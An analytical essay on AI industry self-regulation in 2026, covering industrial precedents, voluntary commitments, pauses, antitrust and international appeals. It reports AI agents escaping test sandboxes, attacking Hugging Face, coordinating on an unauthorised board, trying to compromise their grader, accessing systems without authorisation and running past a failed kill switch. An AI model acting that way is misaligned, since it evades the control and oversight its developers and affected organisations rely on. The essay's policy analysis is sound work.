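Industries sometimes try to police themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association of American chemical makers later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required its members to promise to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections and no serious penalty for companies that ignored the codes.

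In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government. Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, and afterwards they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suspected that the programme attracted companies that wanted its good reputation without doing the work.

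Companies chose whether to belong, so this comparison can't show that joining made them worse. The programme also seems to have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that participating plants had substantially fewer accidents than similar plants outside the programme. This may be because one company's explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, while the public seldom notices a small increase in routine emissions.

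American nuclear reactor operators had a stronger version of that motive. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every operator joined. Joseph Rees (1994) describes the institute's work in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

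The institute regularly sent teams of experienced engineers, some from other companies, to examine each plant. It graded the plants and told the chief executives how they compared with one another. Even executives who cared little about an inspector's checklist disliked looking incompetent in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also required membership in the institute and considered the grades when setting premiums.

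Peer pressure was sometimes not enough on its own. The institute complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The institute then took its criticism to the company's board, and senior executives left. Rees argues that the regulator's power to intervene made the industry's private criticism much harder to dismiss.

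Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one per reactor each year in the early 1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so not all of the decline was due to the institute. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Both the institute and the regulator had missed the damage.

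Most electricity companies in the 1980s also had a local monopoly and could recover safety costs from their customers, so one company lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor more safely. An AI developer that gave the same help to a competitor might lose customers or part of its technical lead.

### Which of these pressures exist for AI?

The precedents relied on different combinations of pressure:

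| Arrangement | Outside regulator | Loss of market access | Pressure through insurance | Shared cost of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspections | Yes | For countries outside the treaty | No | Little |
| Seabed contracts | Yes, but a company can seek an American permit instead | Limited | No | Little |
| Bangladesh Accord | Weak | Strong, against factories | No | Some, through brands' reputations |
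| Early Responsible Care | Not for its voluntary codes | No | No | Some |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Strong | Little | Yes | Strong |

The nuclear case suggests that a private inspectorate works best when a regulator can shut down a member that ignores it. As of October 2026, no American agency had such licensing power over frontier models. Governments could create a regulator with this power without waiting for a treaty, and a treaty would also need something like it. The regulator would not solve the international problem, because if it answered to a government racing its rivals, it might never use its power.

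Market access looks like the most promising substitute. A refusal to sell advanced chips would hurt a developer immediately, and it could affect even one whose own government wanted it to race. But the United States, the country most able to organise such a refusal, is home to several of the leading developers. The threat would also be weak against a company that already had enough chips for its next model.

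Insurance is less promising for the worst risks. Insurers can price common losses from past claims, but they have no past claims for a loss of control over advanced AI. Some have sought to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. No insurer could pay for a disaster that destroyed much of the economy. Governments could still require developers to insure against smaller accidents, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the developers.

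Laws can also make companies share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all American reactor operators must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible. If five AI developers had such a pool and split the bill equally, each would pay $10 billion for an accident that caused $50 billion of damage. If each developer had a 1% chance per year of causing such an accident, its four rivals' accidents would cost it an expected $400 million a year, so it would gain from paying for inspectors who could reduce their risk. But its own accident would cost it $10 billion instead of $50 billion, which would make it less careful unless the inspectors were good.

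Even without a pool, a disaster at one AI developer could harm the others by bringing stricter rules for all. Holland & Knight reports that the industry treated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a warning. Yet a developer may also gain from a rival's accident by winning its customers and hiring its staff. Reactor operators could not win customers this way, because households served by a local monopoly could not switch electricity companies.

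## What AI developers have done about binding themselves

Since 2023, frontier developers have promised several times to limit what they build or to let outsiders check it, nearly always in documents that no court could enforce. Researchers have scored how well the companies kept some of the early promises. Better evidence came in 2026, when two leading companies stopped work they had planned to do.

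### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine others joined over the next year. The companies promised, for example, to have outsiders test their systems before release and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

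These scores measure disclosure, which may differ a lot from conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reasons not to publish. Several of the 16 companies, such as Adobe, were also not frontier developers, so the average is weak evidence about the companies that an oversight body would most need to restrain.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise closer to what an oversight body might demand, and four more joined later. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable and publish a plan for staying below it. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

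Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by 2025. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged them against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any of the frameworks specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, so it would be hard to show that a company had failed to pause when it should have. The scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies kept them, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

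Companies also interpreted the promises themselves. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google had called the March version experimental and maintained that it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

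### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had made the clearest promise, committing in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

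Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

In terms of the payoff tables, Anthropic had promised to hold back even if it was the only developer to do so, and it withdrew the promise before having to act on it. Under the new policy, it might still pause if it was far ahead, when a pause would set it back least. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens voluntary restraint, though a company that wanted to drop a promise for other reasons would probably also blame its competitors.

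### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95% were running an unreleased research model. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

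Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and got into outside organisations' real systems.

Also in July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to Scripps News, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers could not commit their employers to anything, though some later coverage attributed the letter to the laboratories.

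In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

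In September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. On 20 September, an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of its latest model. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left OpenAI itself to decide when that condition was met.

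### Amodei's three steps, and what his rivals accepted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He worried that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and that the Hugging Face attack might be a mild example of what was to come. He also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). But he did not ask anyone to stop, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

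He proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Holland & Knight say he compared these evaluators to the federal supervisors inside large American banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For instance, a developer whose model could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified tests before developing it further. Companies might also limit the computation used for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which would require some way of checking compliance.

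Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators might expose its mistakes, but they would not slow it down unless it chose to act on their findings. The measures that would slow development came in the later steps, which needed the cooperation of competitors and governments.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and he also promised to give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This rejects the main part of the proposal. Withholding a finished model would not have stopped the July attack, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released. Musk also suggested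 that competing laboratories test one another's models before release.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, but he had less power to commit Google than before. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August, though he remained DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for coordination because he thought laboratories already had strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

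Zuckerberg's argument would be good if a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, but it would not have to in the largest disasters, as the earlier liability example showed.

Nobody in this exchange accepted a specific limit on the speed or size of their training runs, and the companies had strong commercial reasons not to. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible stock market listing, and that xAI, Musk's AI company, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

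### The White House accord

On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes the accord as a single page of 308 words. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, and give an internal team the power to verify its safety controls. It should also submit to an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this.

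Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding, because it consists of things that companies "should" do, with no deadlines or penalties. It also doesn't name the auditors. Under American law against deceiving the public, a company could get into trouble for falsely claiming to have hired an auditor, but not for openly going without one.

Even full compliance with the accord wouldn't slow any company down, because none of its measures limits what a company may build or how fast. AI Central adds that every frontier laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the accord when they later announced arrangements with evaluators, so it may have done some good, but they had committed to using those evaluators more than two weeks before signing it.

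The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, disclosed the next day that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It planned to demand information and compel executives to testify about how the companies contained their agents and disclosed incidents. The accord gives auditors no comparable powers.

### When competitors agree to slow down

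Amodei's proposal for coordination between companies has a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is one of the clearest examples.

If the only purpose of an agreement is to restrict output, it is illegal "per se", which means that judges will not consider its actual effects or any justification for it. If the restriction accompanies a legitimate joint activity, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these tests would decide a case about an AI slowdown. A court would be much more suspicious of laboratories that agreed to slow down together than of laboratories that jointly funded safety research while each set its own timetable.

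Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and engineers couldn't overrule that decision. AI developers would be making a similar argument, and if they lost, they would owe private plaintiffs three times the damages.

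On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they claim that an agreement between the companies to slow AI development makes the subscriptions less valuable. They say the July letter laid the groundwork for the agreement, which the companies largely reached on 12 September, when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

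The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and the executives' public statements are weak evidence of one. Altman promised to admit evaluators, Musk doubted that research would slow, and nobody named a limit. Private discussions might be more revealing. etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had held several working-group meetings since July, but these were about a body that would set safety standards, not an agreement to slow down. No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December. Even a weak case can make companies more cautious, because it may force them to hand over their internal messages.

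Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. By October the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

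AI developers who asked for an antitrust exemption got little sympathy. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together sounded like "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought an exemption unnecessary because antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, also thought existing law sufficient, and offered to meet any laboratory that had a concern.

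Woodward mentioned a 2014 policy statement in which the government reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks. Mondaq considers this a useful precedent for sharing warnings about an AI model's vulnerabilities or about criminals who misuse it. It is much less useful for agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which directly affect competition. The officials' answer is therefore convincing for much of safety cooperation, but it doesn't cover the slowdown Amodei wanted.

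Companies have also had very little official guidance. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that in December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In July 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC were still working on replacements, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Woodward said in September that his department was considering guidance on AI safety in particular.

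The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the opinions of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but would have welcomed guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter wouldn't prevent customers from suing. One expert pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate frontier models in advance.

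A statutory limit would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. Antitrust law should therefore be much less of an obstacle to an oversight body that governments create than to one that developers set up by themselves.

### Would coordination protect the leading companies?

Ferguson's suspicion has considerable support outside government. AI Central argues that the six companies behind the White House accord described arrangements they already had, so they would already comply if Congress turned the accord into law. Smaller companies and developers who publish their models' weights would have to pay to create the same arrangements. A company that helps set a safety threshold also gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market.

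The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* made a similar complaint on China's behalf. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing who was invited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation even when people accused it of trying to control its own regulators. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he claimed that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

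OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. They would come under the standards only if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry still feared that open-model developers would have little say in writing the standards.

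Whether a rule protects the leaders depends largely on which models it covers and how long it lasts. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. If only the most capable models need an audit, the smaller company pays nothing until it has nearly caught up. A temporary cap on model capability would let smaller companies catch up while the leaders waited, but a permanent cap would protect the leaders from being overtaken.

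The critics have shown that the leading companies could benefit from regulation. That is a good reason to keep those companies from writing it, but it isn't evidence that the dangers are imaginary, since a rule might both reduce the risk of a catastrophe and make it harder to start an AI company.

### A standards body and some inspectors

The planned standards authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also work out what laboratories must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. The founders hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

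They had first wanted a government-backed body. 李 says the White House drafted an order for a joint public–private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, objected publicly. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything further.

The comparison with the brokers' regulator therefore makes the standards authority look stronger than it would be. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to that regulator, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. An AI developer that disliked one of the standards authority's decisions could presumably resign and keep selling its models. Unless Congress made membership compulsory, the authority would lack serious penalties, as the chemical makers' early programme did.

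Companies have made more progress in letting outside evaluators in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but its argument is sound, because an evaluator who first saw the model shortly before its release would have arrived after the attack.

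On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It would rather have outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. By contrast, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on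 chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval before it publishes anything.

These terms seem to have been hard to get. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner and that it pays directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

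On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks the assessors are good choices, but says the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard, and did not mention Altman's promise.

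Fudenberg and Koh suggested evaluators of this kind so that companies would learn sooner if a competitor was cheating. That benefit is still mostly hypothetical, since the companies haven't agreed on any limit to cheat on. The evaluators can tell the public that a company is behaving recklessly, but they can't make it stop, and the company could probably end their access. The evaluators are also gaining experience that inspectors for a future oversight body would need.

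The developers were no closer to an agreed limit by December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation but still regarded a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough, because making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wanted to pause as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement.

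On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and those who deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National reports that the principles are not meant to shape regulation.

### Why a company would stop by itself

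The developers' statements in 2026 were much more ambitious than their actions, but some of the actions were costly.

| What developers did in 2026 | Main cost to them | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Paused training | Weeks of work on new models | Some delay |
| Cancelled a release | Revenue from the model | Delayed its use more than the research behind it |
| Admitted evaluators | Risk to secrets and reputation | None directly |
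| Signed the White House accord | Little | None |
| Endorsed a slower pace | Some legal risk | None by itself |

The pauses seem to conflict with the prisoner's dilemma account, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without assurance that others would do the same.

However, each company had just lost control of some of its systems. Continuing could have led to more break-ins, lawsuits from victims, lost customer trust, and new laws. An airline that grounds a faulty aircraft loses ticket sales to its rivals, but it may lose much more if the aircraft crashes.

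Suppose that a two-week pause costs a company $1 billion and reduces the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. The accident would cost the company $30 billion and everyone else $3 trillion. The pause saves the company an expected $1.2 billion, which is more than it costs, so the company should pause even if its competitors don't. Pausing for another six months would remove the remaining 1% risk at a cost of $13 billion. That would save the public an expected $30 billion but the company only $0.3 billion, so the company would resume work.

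The actual pauses resemble the two-week one. They followed the companies' own accidents and mostly covered the kinds of work involved. Neither company made its pause conditional on what competitors did. The August pauses lasted weeks. The cancelled release also fits this pattern. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, a serious defect in a product people are supposed to trust with their work.

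Liability, security and reputation therefore seem to explain the pauses well enough. The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race story, in which a developer never slows down unless its rivals do. But they don't show that developers would accept a longer delay for the sake of people outside the company, which an oversight body would have to secure. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge and the employees' letter about competitive pressure are better evidence on that question. Neither is enough to tell whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both games a company that expects its rivals to race will race too.

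A company might also have paused partly to encourage its rivals to do the same, as Lifland wants the United States to do with China. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in August, but each had its own accidents to deal with. A developer would give stronger evidence of this motive by staying paused after fixing the fault that made it stop, or by offering to accept a specific limit if its competitors did too.

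## What governments have proposed, agreed and refused

Developers that agree among themselves to slow down may face an antitrust suit, so governments could more easily limit frontier AI. Governments launched several international initiatives on AI safety in 2025 and 2026, but as of early December 2026, none required any developer to build less, admit an inspector or pay a penalty.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on AI that about 60 countries, including China, had accepted. That September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. In the same week more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on international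 "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). As of December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

### Twenty countries ask for an institution

On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a short appeal at the UN in New York. The text, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests. Companies should test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain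 capability thresholds.

The list has 22 people on it, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, though many news reports said that 22 countries had signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The 20 countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that Japan and India were also missing. None of these seven countries appears to have signed since.

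Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reported, but the appeal is much vaguer than the IAEA's statute. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or merely publishing advice on how to test a model. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. The appeal also does not specify what the states would do once they had convened. Some developer would already have the dangerous capability by then, so the meeting would be more useful if the states had decided beforehand how to respond.

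The appeal doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that the signatories reject a slowdown, which seems too strong, at least for Støre. He said in a statement accompanying the appeal that development must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). He did not say what that pace was or who would decide it.

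The two leaders also did not insist on a particular home for the institution. Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* takes this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because these smaller groups of large economies are more focused. Taiwan would also be a difficulty for a UN body, because it is the main maker of AI chips but not a UN member, and China would oppose its joining as a state.

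In the second-order free-rider problem, every state would prefer to leave the work of founding an institution to others. Norway and Finland did some of that work, but an appeal takes only some diplomats' time. The signatories also had little to lose, because most of the companies that an institution would restrain are American or Chinese.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands, which signed the appeal, could in principle refuse to supply chip factories that sell to developers outside an agreement. The appeal contains no such threat, and carrying it out would be risky because ASML depends on American parts and the United States could retaliate.

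### The Paris Call

President Macron of France held a meeting on 9 November that produced a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. All of these countries except France had also signed the September appeal. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

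The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promised to publish the less sensitive results in one place and improve early warnings of serious incidents. Developers would disclose known risks, give qualified evaluators access and build in ways to shut their models down. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

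The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so a developer could keep every promise and still decide for itself how much danger to accept, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024. The French government's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The promise on liability is probably the most valuable, because a law that made developers pay for harm abroad would make carelessness more expensive. But the governments have only promised to clarify liability, and none of the six countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

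Britain and Japan attended the meeting without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has his own plan to broker a global agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

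The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement, and its declarations are not legally binding.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Washington in late September. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

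Mint reports that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up the direct channel. He also said neither country should have any illusions about their differences.

After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to VOA. By contrast, both governments published the agreement President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

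The new understanding covers more decisions, but it is harder to hold either government to it. An officer who picks each target is involved in the decision, but arguably so is one who approves a computer's list of 500 targets in a minute. If the governments later disagree about which they meant, they will have no text to consult. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before their adversaries do. Either side might therefore be tempted to reduce the officer's role to a formality. The understanding also concerns the use of AI in war, so both countries could comply with it fully while racing to build more capable systems.

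The incident channel could be more useful. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation from Washington that this was an accident would make Beijing less likely to retaliate. The July attack on Hugging Face makes such a case easy to imagine, but it also shows how the channel could fail. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. A government can't explain an accident it doesn't know about, and it may prefer not to admit one. The other side may also not answer, as when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

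The two governments did not agree to limit training runs or the capabilities of their models. Neither agreed to let the other, or anyone else, inspect its data centres, and they set no penalties for breaking the understandings they reached.

### Why each side refused more

In November Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not permit rules that destroyed its potential. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". Some American politicians want much more regulation, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

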